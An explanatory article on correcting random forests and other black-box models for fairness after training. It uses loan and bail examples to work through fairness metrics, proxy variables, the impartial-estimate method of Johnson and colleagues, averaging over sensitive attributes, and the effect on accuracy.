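# Correcting random forests and other black-box models for fairness after training

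## What it means to correct a trained model for fairness

Banks, employers and universities use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a place. A model can predict well and still produce different results for people of different race, sex or age, which researchers call sensitive attributes. One remedy is post-hoc correction, also called post-processing, in which developers train the model for accuracy alone and someone then changes its predictions, or the model itself, until the results meet a chosen standard of fairness. The model before that change is called the base model.

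A lender might buy a random forest from a vendor. The lender submits an applicant's income, education, credit history and address, and receives a score, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. It approves applicants who score above 0.5. After some months, the lender notices that it turns down one group far more often than another. It can't rebuild the forest because it has no access to the vendor's code or training data, but it can change the scores or how it uses them.

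### Trees, forests and boosting

A random forest consists of decision trees. Each node of a tree tests one input, such as whether income exceeds $40,000, and the answer sends the record down the left or right branch to another test or to a leaf, where the path ends. During training, an algorithm picks each test by searching for the split that best separates people who repaid a loan from those who defaulted. A leaf predicts the majority outcome among the training records that reached it, as the online text *Post-processing Algorithms* explains. If two of the three training records in a leaf defaulted, the tree classifies every new applicant who reaches that leaf as a defaulter. The leaf can also give a score, here a one-in-three chance of repayment.

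Large single trees fit the accidents of their training data. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, dealt with this by growing many trees and making them differ. Each tree trains on its own random sample, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of the records. At each node the algorithm may choose only among a small random group of inputs. The trees then vote on a class, or the forest averages their numbers. Breiman proved that for numerical predictions (and trees that are right on average)

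forest error ≤ ρ̄ × average error of a single tree,

where error means mean squared error and ρ̄ is the correlation between the errors of two trees. The randomness is there to push ρ̄ down, because mistakes that differ from tree to tree partly cancel. On a German credit data set with 1,000 records, the average single tree misclassified 33.3% of cases and the forest 24.4%.

Boosting also combines trees, but grows them in sequence. AdaBoost, the version Breiman used for comparison, gives more weight to the records that the latest tree got wrong, so that the next tree concentrates on them. It did slightly better than the forest on the credit data, with an error rate of 23.5%. Wrong labels can mislead AdaBoost, because a mislabelled record keeps counting as an error and gaining weight. When Breiman randomly changed 5% of the labels in a set of breast cancer records, AdaBoost's error rate rose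 by 43.2% in relative terms, compared with 1.8% for the forest. The forest is robust only to random errors, and will learn errors that consistently fall on one group as it would any other pattern.

A person can trace an applicant's path through one small tree, but can't usefully do so for a hundred unpruned trees at once. Breiman himself called a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation. As a partial substitute, he shuffled the values of one input at a time and recorded how much the error rose. This ranks the inputs by importance, but it doesn't show how they combine or whether one of them is a proxy for race.

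Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* (Johnson, Foster and Stine, 2016) uses the random forest as its "canonical black-box" and points out that most models in private companies are proprietary, so a correction has to work without knowledge of how the model arrived at its estimates. In this sense, a black box is any model that people use only through its predictions, even if it is a single short decision tree.

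### Before, during and after training

Researchers usually sort fairness methods by when they are applied. Pre-processing changes the training data. For this stage, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists reweighting, resampling and learned representations that obscure sensitive information while keeping the rest. In-processing changes how the model is trained, for example by adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss function, the quantity the algorithm minimises. Post-processing works on the finished model and leaves the data and training unchanged.

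A developer free to choose might well prefer to intervene during training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that this approach, called in-processing, typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because the algorithm optimises for both together, while post-processing is attractive because it avoids retraining. Developers seem to follow this ranking in practice. Among the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 44.8% used in-processing and 37.9% used pre-processing, and post-processing was the least popular.

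People who publish their code on GitHub generally control their own training, but the lender doesn't. Narla (2026) observes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that both earlier interventions need direct access to the training pipeline. If a vendor retrains on its own schedule or offers only an interface that returns predictions, correction after training is the only option left. It is also the practical option for a bank whose own model has been in service for years and would be slow and expensive to rebuild.

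### Four ways to count

Whether the lender's forest needs correcting depends on what the lender counts. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and the lender knows who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 72 | 45 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Would default, but approved | 10 | 10 |
| All approved | 82 | 55 |

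**Demographic parity** requires that every group receive favourable predictions at the same rate. The forest fails this test because it approves 82% of group A and 55% of group B. Exact equality is rare in real data, and Narla describes two conventions for judging how much of a difference matters. Researchers commonly accept a difference below 0.1; the forest's is 0.27. The four-fifths rule, which comes from US guidelines on employment discrimination, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is 67% of group A's, which is below that threshold.

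**Equal opportunity** requires the same true positive rate in every group, so the model must approve the same share of the people who would repay. The forest meets this requirement because it approves 72 of 80 such people in group A and 45 of 50 in group B, or 90% in both.

**Equalized odds** requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves. The forest approves 10 of 20 would-be defaulters in group A (50%) and 10 of 50 in group B (20%), so it fails equalized odds.

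The **mean gap**, which some papers call the discrimination score, is the difference between two groups' average predictions. If the forest's scores average 0.75 in group A and 0.55 in group B, the mean gap is 0.20, whatever cut-off the lender uses for approval. For the decisions, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the mean gap is the difference in approval rates, 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27.

These criteria generally conflict when groups repay at different rates. Narla cites a 2017 proof by Chouldechova that several common fairness measures cannot all hold at once except under narrow conditions. In the example, a forest with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups would satisfy equalized odds but still approve 76 people from group A and 55 from group B.

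### Redlining and proxies

The obvious repair is to delete the sensitive attribute from the data and retrain the model. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is direct discrimination on a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a rule that never mentions the trait disproportionately burdens one group. Deleting race from the inputs has some legal appeal because the model can then no longer use it directly to treat applicants differently, but the model can still easily have a disparate impact.

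The standard example, redlining, comes from American mortgage lending. In the 1930s, maps of cities such as Birmingham, Alabama, graded neighbourhoods by lending risk and coloured the "hazardous" ones red. A bank could refuse loans in the red areas without knowing any applicant's race, but its refusals fell mainly on black, inner-city neighbourhoods. Johnson and colleagues use "redlining" for any such use of covariates (the inputs to a model) that are associated with a sensitive attribute. An input used in this way is called a proxy.

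Education can act as a proxy for group membership just as address can, though less obviously. Johnson and colleagues show this with a simplified data set of 1,000 borrowers. Within each group, the default rate is 30 percentage points higher for borrowers with low education than for those with high education: 50% against 20% in one group, and 40% against 10% in the other. When group membership is removed and default is predicted from education alone, the predicted rates are 47.5% for low education and 12.5% for high education, a difference of 35 points. The extra five points arise because three quarters of the low-education borrowers belong to the group that defaults more, so education partly acts as a proxy for group membership. The mean gap between the groups shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17, and the remaining gap combines this proxy effect with the real difference in education between them.

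The problem is worse in real models, which have many more inputs. A visit to one website may be only slightly more common among women than among men, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such differences, and together they can identify a person's sex fairly well. In *Predictably Unequal?*, a study of US mortgages, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways that better prediction technology can change outcomes across groups. A more flexible model may uncover real structural relationships between inputs and default, or it may triangulate characteristics that the lender had excluded. Deleting a column does not prevent triangulation, and a forest is well suited to it because each path through a tree combines several inputs.

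### Legitimate and suspect covariates

If almost any input can be a proxy, the lender can't throw out everything that correlates with race, because little would remain to predict with. Driving the mean gap to zero isn't obviously right either. Johnson and colleagues object that the mean gap ignores the other explanatory variables, which may acceptably explain some of the difference in expected creditworthiness.

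One approach divides the inputs other than the sensitive attributes, s, into two kinds. A *legitimate covariate*, x, is one whose differences between groups can fairly lead to different predictions, such as education or credit history for a loan. If one group has more education on average, and education predicts repayment, that group may fairly receive better scores on average. A *suspect covariate*, w, may inform the prediction but must not be used to tell the groups apart. Address is the usual example. Living on a particular street doesn't make anyone a better borrower, but address may help predict something that does, such as education, when the lender has no record of it. The lender may use address for that purpose but not as a substitute for race. One way to separate the two uses is to fit a second regression that includes the sensitive attribute.

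No algorithm can decide which inputs belong in which category. It can measure how closely education follows group membership, but it can't determine whether the association is benign or the product of unfair restrictions. Johnson and colleagues leave that judgment to causal inference, social science and ethics, and use schools as an example. Finland's system rests on equal access to education wherever a child grows up, whereas school quality in the United States varies widely. Education data could therefore be legitimate in a Finnish model and suspect in an American one.

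*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a decision tree trained on Japanese credit data without gender, to test whether the tree would find a proxy for it. The paper discusses joblessness as an input that a lender could still defend as a business necessity in judging creditworthiness. Somebody has to accept or reject that defence before the correction starts, and whether the corrected predictions are fair depends on that decision.

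After sorting the covariates, the lender must still decide whether to include the sensitive attribute in training and which outcome to use for measuring accuracy. In the example above, deleting the attribute let education absorb some of its influence, and Johnson and colleagues argue that any correction needs the attribute because nobody can check for discrimination without it. But a model that takes race as an input appears to do what anti-discrimination law forbids. As for the outcome, the lender's files contain the recorded one, and if that record is biased against one group, a corrected model can match the files less accurately while coming closer to the truth.

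## Making a model's predictions impartial with a second regression

A lender that deletes race from its inputs meets one simple definition of fairness, under which two applicants who differ only in race get the same score. Johnson and colleagues call this property indifference and reject it as a definition of fairness because it rules out affirmative action, and because any model that omits the sensitive attribute s satisfies it, even one that redlines by address. They instead call an estimate impartial if it is built in a way that keeps s from influencing it, either directly or through other inputs. They work this out for linear regression first and then apply it to the output of a random forest.

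### What deleting s does to the other coefficients

Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs. It uses the weights, or coefficients, that make the squared errors on the data as small as possible. Let Y be 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and let x be a legitimate covariate such as education. The *full regression* includes the sensitive attribute and the *restricted regression* leaves it out:

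full: Y = β₀ + βₛs + βₓx + error

restricted: Y = α₀ + αₓx + error

A third regression, which predicts s from x, connects the two. If its slope is λ, then

αₓ = βₓ + λβₛ.

The direct part, βₓ, is the difference that education makes among people of the same group. The indirect part, λβₛ, is the product of how strongly education predicts group membership and how much membership matters for default. If either factor is zero, deleting s does no harm. Otherwise, the coefficient on education absorbs the influence of s.

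The earlier education example, with 1,000 borrowers, shows how large the effect is. Most borrowers in one group, L, have low education, and most in the other, H, have high education.

| | L, low education | H, low education | L, high education | H, high education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 450 | 150 | 100 | 300 |
| Defaults | 225 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Default rate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

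With s = 1 for group H and x = 1 for high education, the full regression reproduces the four rates exactly as 0.5 − 0.1s − 0.3x. The restricted regression gives 0.475 − 0.35x. Group H makes up 25% of the low-education borrowers and 75% of the high-education ones, so λ is 0.5. The indirect part is therefore 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, which is the five-point proxy effect.

### Formal equality of opportunity

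The first impartial estimate keeps βₓ and discards the rest of what s contributed. The analyst fits the full regression, s included, and then leaves s out when predicting:

formal estimate = β₀ + βₓx.

The analyst first centres s by subtracting its average (0.45, the share of borrowers in group H), so that the average prediction stays unchanged. In a linear model, this has the same effect as averaging the full model's predictions over s. The prediction is then 0.455 for low-education borrowers and 0.155 for high-education borrowers in both groups. The difference between education levels is back to 30 points, and the mean gap is 0.15, compared with 0.17 when the lender simply deletes s.

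Economists who studied salary discrimination had already computed estimates of this kind as a preliminary step, but they didn't argue that the estimates were fair. Johnson and colleagues do, using an argument from political philosophy. *Formal equality of opportunity* requires that anyone may apply for a benefit and that it goes to the applicants with the most merit. For a loan, merit means low risk. If group H has more education because its families value schooling more, the difference is benign and the lender may act on it.

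The argument rests on the "fairness assumption" that sensitive attributes "are not or ought not be" a relevant source of merit. The factual form, "are not", means that a lender with complete information would learn nothing more about an applicant's risk from s. In real files, s usually does help predict default, but under this assumption that is because it stands in for missing information, such as future income. A lender that uses s this way is generalising about a group, perhaps accurately, but the law often forbids it. The "ought not" form covers cases where the factual claim is false. The calculation is the same for both forms, so the lender cannot tell from the result which one it is relying on.

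The regression also separates two legal concepts, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Part of s can be predicted from x, and the rest cannot. Johnson and colleagues identify the effect of the unpredictable part in the full regression with disparate treatment, because it can only come from looking at group membership itself, and the effect of the predictable part with disparate impact. Deleting s removes the disparate treatment but leaves the disparate impact in the coefficient on education, while the formal estimate removes both.

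### Substantive equality of opportunity

Suppose only the upper caste in a society has the time and money to educate its children. Lower-caste applicants are allowed to apply for every post, and every post goes to the best candidate, yet the upper caste gets them all. *Substantive equality of opportunity* also requires that everyone have a real chance to acquire merit. On this view, education in such a society is a suspect covariate, w, because the difference between the castes' average education levels is a product of injustice.

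The second impartial estimate therefore removes that difference before using the covariate. The analyst regresses w on s, which for two groups just means finding each group's average, and keeps only how far each person stands from the average of their own group. The coefficient on w still comes from a regression that includes s:

substantive estimate = overall average + β_w × (w − average of w in the person's group).

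In group L, 18% of people are highly educated, compared with 67% in group H. A highly educated member of L is therefore further above their group's average than a highly educated member of H, and gets more credit for their education. University admissions offices do something similar when they compare applicants' test scores within a region to allow for differences in school budgets and test preparation.

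| Predicted default rate | L, low | H, low | L, high | H, high | Mean gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.438 |
| s deleted | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.440 |
| Formal | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.15 | 0.441 |
| Substantive | 0.39 | 0.535 | 0.09 | 0.235 | 0 | 0.454 |
| Same rate for all | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0 | 0.472 |

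The last column is the root mean squared error against the defaults in the data. Johnson and colleagues instead report the square root of the summed errors. They also give the overall default rate as 0.35, but 335 defaults among 1,000 borrowers is 0.335. A lender required to close the mean gap would prefer the substantive estimates to a single rate for everyone, because they still use education and so predict better.

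Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the substantive estimates look odd. At equal education, members of group H default less often than members of L, yet the estimates put them at higher risk. A low-education borrower from H gets an estimate of 0.535, although only 40% of such borrowers default. This is discrimination against H unless one accepts the premise that the education gap is unjust. Even with that premise, the estimate is not a forecast in the ordinary sense, and a bank that used it to set interest rates would charge these borrowers for defaults they don't cause. The adjustment is also crude because it gives every member of L the same allowance, including those who grew up with every advantage. Johnson and colleagues accept that in such cases the estimate only approximates a fair correction, and that the ideal sensitive attribute would measure opportunity itself.

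A private bank may argue that it should only have to meet formal equality, because it didn't create the inequality in schools and can't repair it. If a government wants loans priced according to the substantive estimates, the bank can use the formal estimates to calculate its expected profit on those loans and compare it with the profit from the loans it would have chosen to make. The government would have to pay the bank the shortfall to carry out the policy.

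### The correction for a black box

A lender can apply the same adjustment to a vendor's forest, even though the forest has no coefficients to keep or discard. Johnson and colleagues treat the forest's output, which they write Y†, as one more covariate. It is a suspect covariate because it probably helps to predict default but may also separate the groups in ways that nobody can inspect.

In full, the lender does the following:

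1. Collect records that contain the outcome Y, the sensitive attribute s and the other covariates, sorted into legitimate (x) and suspect (w). Run the base model on each record to get Y†. Centre s.
2. Regress Y on s, x, w and Y† together, and keep the coefficients.
3. Regress Y† on s and x. Do the same for each suspect covariate in w.
4. From Y† and from each suspect covariate, subtract the part that step 3 attributes to s.
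5. Compute the corrected prediction from the coefficients of step 2, using x as it stands and the adjusted versions of w and Y†, and leaving out the term for s.
6. For a new applicant, get the base model's score and repeat steps 4 and 5 with the same coefficients.

The procedure works even if s was among the forest's inputs. To show this, Johnson and colleagues trained the forest on s in their test on wine ratings.

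The loan example is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose a black box returns the four default rates 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the lender regards education as suspect. In step 2 the score gets a coefficient of 1 and s a coefficient of 0, because the scores are already exact. (Education has to stay out of this regression, since in so small an example s and education together determine the score completely.) With no legitimate covariates, steps 3 and 4 amount to subtracting each group's average score, 0.445 for L and 0.20 for H. Adding back the overall average of 0.335 gives

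L, low education: 0.5 − 0.445 + 0.335 = 0.39

H, low education: 0.4 − 0.20 + 0.335 = 0.535

L, high education: 0.2 − 0.445 + 0.335 = 0.09

H, high education: 0.1 − 0.20 + 0.335 = 0.235.

These are the substantive estimates, and the lender reached them without fitting a model of its own on education.

If the lender regards education as legitimate, step 3 includes it, and the coefficient on membership of group H is only −0.1. The subtraction then lowers group L's scores by 0.045 and raises group H's by 0.055. The resulting formal estimates are 0.455 for low-education borrowers and 0.155 for high-education borrowers in both groups. The black box and its original scores are the same in both cases, so the estimates differ only because the lender classified education differently.

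For step 3, Johnson and colleagues also describe a more direct method, regressing the suspect covariates on s alone. The two methods give the same result when no covariate is legitimate. Otherwise, the direct method also removes group differences in Y† that education would explain, which the lender has declared acceptable. The version of step 3 listed above matches their formal definition and the derivation in their appendix.

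### Scoring an estimate for impartiality

An auditor may want to check a set of predictions without knowing how anyone produced them. For this purpose Johnson and colleagues turn the construction into four conditions. They start from the errors of an impartial estimate. Such an estimate ignores whatever s contributed, so its error must consist of a multiple of s plus noise that has nothing to do with any covariate. It follows that

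- the errors average zero, once s is centred;
- the errors correlate with each legitimate covariate only as much as that covariate's correlation with s would produce;
- the same holds for each suspect covariate;
- the part of the prediction that no linear function of x accounts for is uncorrelated with s.

The last condition separates legitimate from suspect covariates, because it allows group differences to affect the prediction only through x. The second condition detects redlining. When a lender deletes s, the model underestimates defaults in L and overestimates them in H, so its errors correlate with s. Because s correlates with education, the errors should correlate with education too, but least squares makes them uncorrelated with it.

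The *impartiality score* adds up the amounts by which a set of predictions misses the four conditions and divides by the number of covariates. When s is centred, the score runs from 0, for an impartial estimate, to 1. In the loan example, the full regression scores about 0.44 and the restricted regression about 0.02. The five-point proxy effect barely raises the score, because the score measures it against all the unpredictable variation in who defaults. In a model with many inputs, dividing by the number of covariates can dilute a violation further. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't redline. It is no evidence of accuracy, since adding random noise to an impartial estimate leaves it impartial. Johnson and colleagues leave open how far above zero a score must be before an auditor can rule out chance, and they point out that this would matter in court.

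### Equal averages and unequal decisions

The substantive correction makes the groups' average predictions equal, but a lender that approves or refuses people acts on individual scores. Suppose it refuses anyone with a predicted default rate above 0.3. With the original scores, it refuses all 600 low-education borrowers and approves the other 400, so it approves 18% of group L and 67% of group H. The corrected scores reduce the gap between the groups' average predictions from 0.25 to zero, but every decision stays the same. Among the people who went on to repay, the lender approves 26% in L and 75% in H both before and after the correction, so the correction doesn't improve equal opportunity or equalized odds.

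At a cut-off of 0.45, the lender approves 18% of L and everyone in H with the original scores, and everyone in L and 67% of H with the corrected scores. Neither outcome satisfies demographic parity. A lender that cares about approval rates or error rates has to adjust those rates directly.

More fundamentally, the method removes only correlation, which is the straight-line part of the relationship between score and group. In the loan example, the corrected scores still identify every borrower's group, since only members of L get 0.39 or 0.09 and only members of H get 0.535 or 0.235. Numerical attributes such as age have a similar problem. If a forest gives lower scores to both the youngest and the oldest applicants, subtracting a straight-line fit on age may change the scores little.

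This limit matters more for forests because they are good at finding effects that hold only for combinations of variables. A forest might penalise members of L with low education but treat everyone with high education alike. If education is suspect, the correction removes the group's average penalty from every member of L, including highly educated members who were never penalised, and those with low education get back less than they lost. The same problem arises with race and sex together, because equal averages for each race and for each sex don't guarantee equal averages for black women and white women.

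Johnson and colleagues allow the regressions to include interactions, which are products of covariates. A product of race and sex counts as sensitive, so the correction can remove it. More surprisingly, they count a product of a sensitive and a legitimate covariate as legitimate. If education lowers risk more in one group than in the other, including the product of education and group brings group membership back into the prediction, and two applicants with equal education can get different formal estimates. Johnson and colleagues also expect the approach to work with more flexible regressions, such as generalised additive models, which fit a curve for each input instead of a straight line.

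*A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) is more critical of this family of methods. It examines two earlier proposals that, much like the substantive estimate, regress the inputs on s and predict from the residuals. It objects that the assumption that makes these regressions linear "holds only rarely if ever in practical use", and that the lender gives up a significant amount of predictive power. The first objection applies fully here. The second depends on how the covariates are sorted. In the loan example, the formal estimate loses almost no accuracy, while the substantive estimate loses noticeably more because it discards the whole difference in education between the groups.

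### Earlier and related methods

Johnson and colleagues set out to improve on a method from Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), who were the first to study how to fit a linear regression while controlling the effect of an attribute such as gender. Calders and colleagues find the coefficients that minimise squared error subject to a constraint, such as both groups having the same average prediction. When every covariate is suspect, the substantive estimate is another way to construct their basic solution.

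The two methods differ in how they use legitimate covariates. Calders and colleagues use them to estimate each person's propensity, the probability of belonging to one group rather than the other. They then sort people into strata with similar propensities and equalise the groups' averages within each stratum. They treat any remaining difference between strata as explained by the covariates.

Johnson and colleagues object that with enough covariates one can often predict group membership almost perfectly. Nearly everyone in the top stratum then belongs to one group and nearly everyone in the bottom stratum to the other, which leaves almost nobody to compare within a stratum. The method doesn't correct differences between strata. In the wine test, it left a mean gap of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for ordinary regression. The loan example illustrates another problem, which doesn't depend on extreme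 propensities. If education is the explanatory covariate, each of the two education levels forms a stratum, and equalising within them gives estimates of 0.475 and 0.125. The lender would get the same estimates by deleting s, so they still include the proxy effect.

*Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning* (Komiyama and Shimao, 2017) applies the same kind of regression before training instead of after it. The first stage cleans the training data, and the second fits the predictive model. Like Johnson and colleagues, Komiyama and Shimao allow for legitimate covariates, which they call explanatory attributes, to avoid reverse discrimination of the kind that the substantive estimates show against group H. Their method also handles numerical sensitive attributes, but the lender with a vendor's forest can't use it because it requires training a new model.

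The 2016 text is still the one for that lender to consult. Johnson and colleagues posted a revised version under a new title in January 2022. The new abstract still covers impartiality and the decomposition of regression coefficients, with more emphasis on proxy variables and on the difference between having full and partial data, but it no longer mentions correcting arbitrary models.

The method cannot treat a covariate as partly legitimate, though Johnson and colleagues would like a way to interpolate. Both impartial estimates require s during fitting. For an ordinary regression under formal equality, the lender needs s only then. To correct a black box, the lender also needs to know each new applicant's group, because step 4 subtracts a different amount for each group. Two applicants with the same forest score and the same education can therefore receive different corrected scores solely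 because one is black and the other white. *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* discusses other methods that use s in prediction and notes that doing so may be unlawful in some jurisdictions.

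## Whether to train the model with the sensitive attribute

To correct a vendor's forest with the method of Johnson and colleagues, a lender has to know each new applicant's group. A developer who controls the training can avoid this requirement by including the sensitive attribute s among the forest's inputs. If s is left out, the correlated inputs pick up part of its effect, as in a regression. A forest trained with s can keep that effect separate, so the developer can then remove it.

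### Deleting s or averaging over it

Let x stand for all the inputs other than s, and let f(x, s) be the default rate among people who have inputs x and belong to group s. An accurate model trained on both will predict f(x, s). An accurate model trained on x alone cannot distinguish the groups, so it predicts the default rate among everyone with inputs x:

s deleted: Σₛ P(s | x) f(x, s).

Here P(s | x) is group s's share of the people with inputs x. A developer who trained with s can instead compute

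s averaged out: Σₛ P(s) f(x, s),

where P(s) is the group's share of the whole population. The two formulas differ only in their weights. In the loan example, group L makes up 75% of the low-education borrowers but 55% of all borrowers, and the default rates at low education are 0.5 in L and 0.4 in H. For a borrower with low education, the predictions are therefore

s deleted: 0.75(0.5) + 0.25(0.4) = 0.475

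s averaged out: 0.55(0.5) + 0.45(0.4) = 0.455.

Averaging over s gives everyone the same weights, so low education no longer counts as evidence of belonging to L. For high education, the predictions are 0.125 and 0.155. The averaged predictions equal the formal estimates from the regression method, but the averaging formula requires no coefficients and works for any model that takes s as an input.

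In practice, the developer runs each applicant through the model once as a member of each group and takes the weighted average of the results. Two applicants with the same x always get the same score, and the lender never has to ask for their race. A lender that bought its forest can do this only if the vendor trained on s and lets customers set the value of s.

Like the formal estimates, the formula treats every input in x as legitimate, so a lender that considers education suspect needs a further correction.

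### The same calculation in criminal justice and insurance

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) applies this idea to bail. American judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial, often using a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight tools commonly used in policing, bail, sentencing and parole, and found that none takes race as an input. Some also leave out education or employment because they correlate with race, but all use criminal history or a similar measure of past crime, which almost certainly correlates with race too.

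The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this remedy in 2011. The developer fits a regression that includes race, then replaces every defendant's value for race with the population average when making predictions. An invented data set of 100 defendants shows the effect.

| | White, no record | White, record | Black, no record | Black, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 35 | 15 | 10 | 40 |
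| Missed a court date | 0 | 10 | 5 | 35 |

A regression on criminal record alone predicts a risk 71 percentage points higher for defendants with a record. When the regression also includes race, a record adds 54 points and being Black adds 33. The first regression attributed the other 17 points to criminal record because record was acting as a proxy for race.

| Average predicted risk | White | Black | Gap |
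|---|---|---|---|
| Race included, no correction | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Race deleted | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Race averaged out | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Everyone scored as white | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The last row is Yang and Dobbie's second proposal. The developer fits the model to white defendants only and applies it to everyone, which amounts to giving the white group all the weight in the averaging formula. They suggest this for cases where police records describe white people's conduct more accurately than Black people's. It changes the overall level of the predictions as well as the gap, with about 37 of the 100 defendants predicted to miss court, compared with 50 in the data. That lower figure makes sense only if the records overstate how often Black defendants miss court. A developer could also fit the model to Black defendants and apply it to everyone, so the choice of weights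 is another judgment that needs to be justified.

Yang and Dobbie call both methods race-neutral. The methods are formally neutral, since two defendants with the same record get the same score. The remaining gap of 0.27 comes entirely from the difference in criminal records. If that difference partly reflects where police patrol, patrol patterns still affect the scores.

Using data from New York City's pretrial system, Yang and Dobbie found that every commonly used input correlates with race, including the current charge, so a developer who excluded everything that correlates with race would have nothing left to predict with. Yang and Dobbie also found that the city could detain substantially fewer Black defendants if it replaced the usual tools with either of their methods. Some of that reduction could come from lower scores overall, at least for the method that scores everyone as white.

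Yang and Dobbie wrote that nobody used these methods in practice, but they cite a report in which Pennsylvania's sentencing commission carried out the training half of the method. The commission found that race and county predicted reoffending. It left both out of its risk scale but controlled for them statistically when it estimated the effects of the other factors.

Insurers face the same problem when they may not base prices on sex or ethnicity. In 2022, Mathias Lindholm and colleagues proposed the averaging formula for insurers and called it discrimination-free pricing. An insurer estimates each customer's expected claims from all the data, including the protected attribute, and then averages over that attribute with the same weights for every customer.

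### What changes with a forest

Filling in the average value of s gives the same result as averaging the predictions for each group in a linear regression, but not in a random forest. Suppose the loan data code group H as 1 and group L as 0, and the average is 0.45. A tree that tests whether s exceeds 0.5 would then send every applicant down the branch for L. The developer instead has to run the forest on each applicant once with each value of s and average the outputs.

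A bigger problem is that a tree may never split on s. Each split is chosen because it reduces the error more than the alternatives, and after splits on good proxies, a split on s reduces it little further. In the loan example, the best first split is on education, which removes 13% of the squared error. Splitting the low-education borrowers by group then removes another 0.5%, and splitting the high-education borrowers removes 0.3%. Some tree-growing software by default ignores any split that removes less than 1% of the original error. With that setting, the tree stops after education and predicts 0.475 and 0.125. A model trained without s makes the same predictions, which include the proxy effect. Averaging over s doesn't change them, because the tree doesn't use s.

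Forests usually grow their trees much deeper, so in this small example they would split on s. With hundreds of inputs they may not, because each node can use only a random handful of them. By the time s is in that handful, earlier splits on address or browsing history may already have sorted people largely by group.

A developer can test whether the forest relies on the sensitive attribute s by switching s for each applicant and recording how far the scores move. If they hardly move, either group membership makes no difference once the other inputs are known or the proxies have absorbed its effect. Comparing actual default rates between groups at the same score can reveal an effect that the forest did not capture. But if the proxies identify the groups almost perfectly, the forest can be accurate for both groups without using s, and neither test will show that the proxies have taken its place.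 Training a separate forest for each group and averaging their predictions forces a distinction between the groups but leaves less data for each forest.

Forests can also let the effect of s depend on any other input, which a plain linear regression can't. In the bail example, the rate of missed court dates is higher for Black defendants by 50 points among those without a record and by 21 points among those with one. A deep tree would learn all four rates exactly. Averaging them over race gives a predicted risk of 0.25 without a record and 0.77 with one. Those predictions add up to about 54 missed court dates among the 100 defendants, compared with 50 in the data, so the developer has to scale the scores back down. An insurer that skipped this step could collect more or less in premiums than it expects to pay in claims.

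In the same example, the averaged score is based on very little data. The figure of 0.25 for defendants without a record is the average of 0 for white defendants and 0.5 for Black defendants, and the 0.5 comes from ten people. With more inputs, some combinations have no people at all. If everyone on a certain street belongs to group H, the average still requires a score for a member of L who lives there. The forest will produce one without any warning that the data contain nobody like that. Before relying on the average, a developer should check how many real people of each group resemble the applicants it describes.

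### Accuracy

Supporters of including the sensitive attribute s in training argue that it improves accuracy, narrows the gaps between groups, and makes correction easier. A study can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

With enough data, adding s shouldn't make a model worse at predicting the recorded outcome. But the gain is often small, as it was in the loan example, because the other inputs already contain much of the same information. Yang and Dobbie cite two real examples of this. The MacArthur study followed more than 1,000 patients after their discharge from psychiatric hospitals and collected 134 risk factors to predict violence. Its researchers dropped race from their models and reported that accuracy changed only trivially. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania left race out of its tool for screening reports of child abuse, partly because adding race had not significantly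 improved accuracy. The designers of a federal parole score, however, accepted some loss of accuracy when they excluded race and sex.

Haeri and Zweig (2020), in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, report clearer gains with random forests. They trained three versions on each of three data sets: one without s, one with s as an ordinary input, and one with a separate forest for each group. They repeated the experiment 30 times, each time training on a random 70% of the records and testing on the rest.

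| Data | Records | Groups | Share with the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: rearrest in Broward County, Florida | 6,172 | Black / everyone else | 53% / 38% |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 32,561 | men / women | 31% / 11% |
| Bank: customer accepts a term deposit | 4,521 | aged 25–65 / other ages | 11% / 29% |

COMPAS is the commercial risk score that Broward County used. On the COMPAS and Adult data, both versions that used s had higher accuracy and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) than the version that didn't. Separate forests did best on the Adult data. On the Bank data, all three versions performed about equally well.

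Haeri and Zweig explain such gains with an imaginary hiring problem in which qualified women stand out by their grades and qualified men by their years of experience. If most of the training records describe men, a simple model without s learns to rely on experience and misclassifies many women. With s, it can apply a different rule to each group. This argument is weaker for a forest than for a linear model, because a forest can learn that either high grades or long experience is enough. The argument applies best when the same grades and experience indicate different levels of qualification for men and women.

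### Gaps between groups

Haeri and Zweig also measured the gaps between groups without correcting the models for fairness. On the Adult data, including sex narrowed the gaps by all four of their measures, among them demographic parity and equalized odds. On the COMPAS data, including race narrowed them by every measure except the difference in accuracy. On the Bank data, including age widened the gaps slightly.

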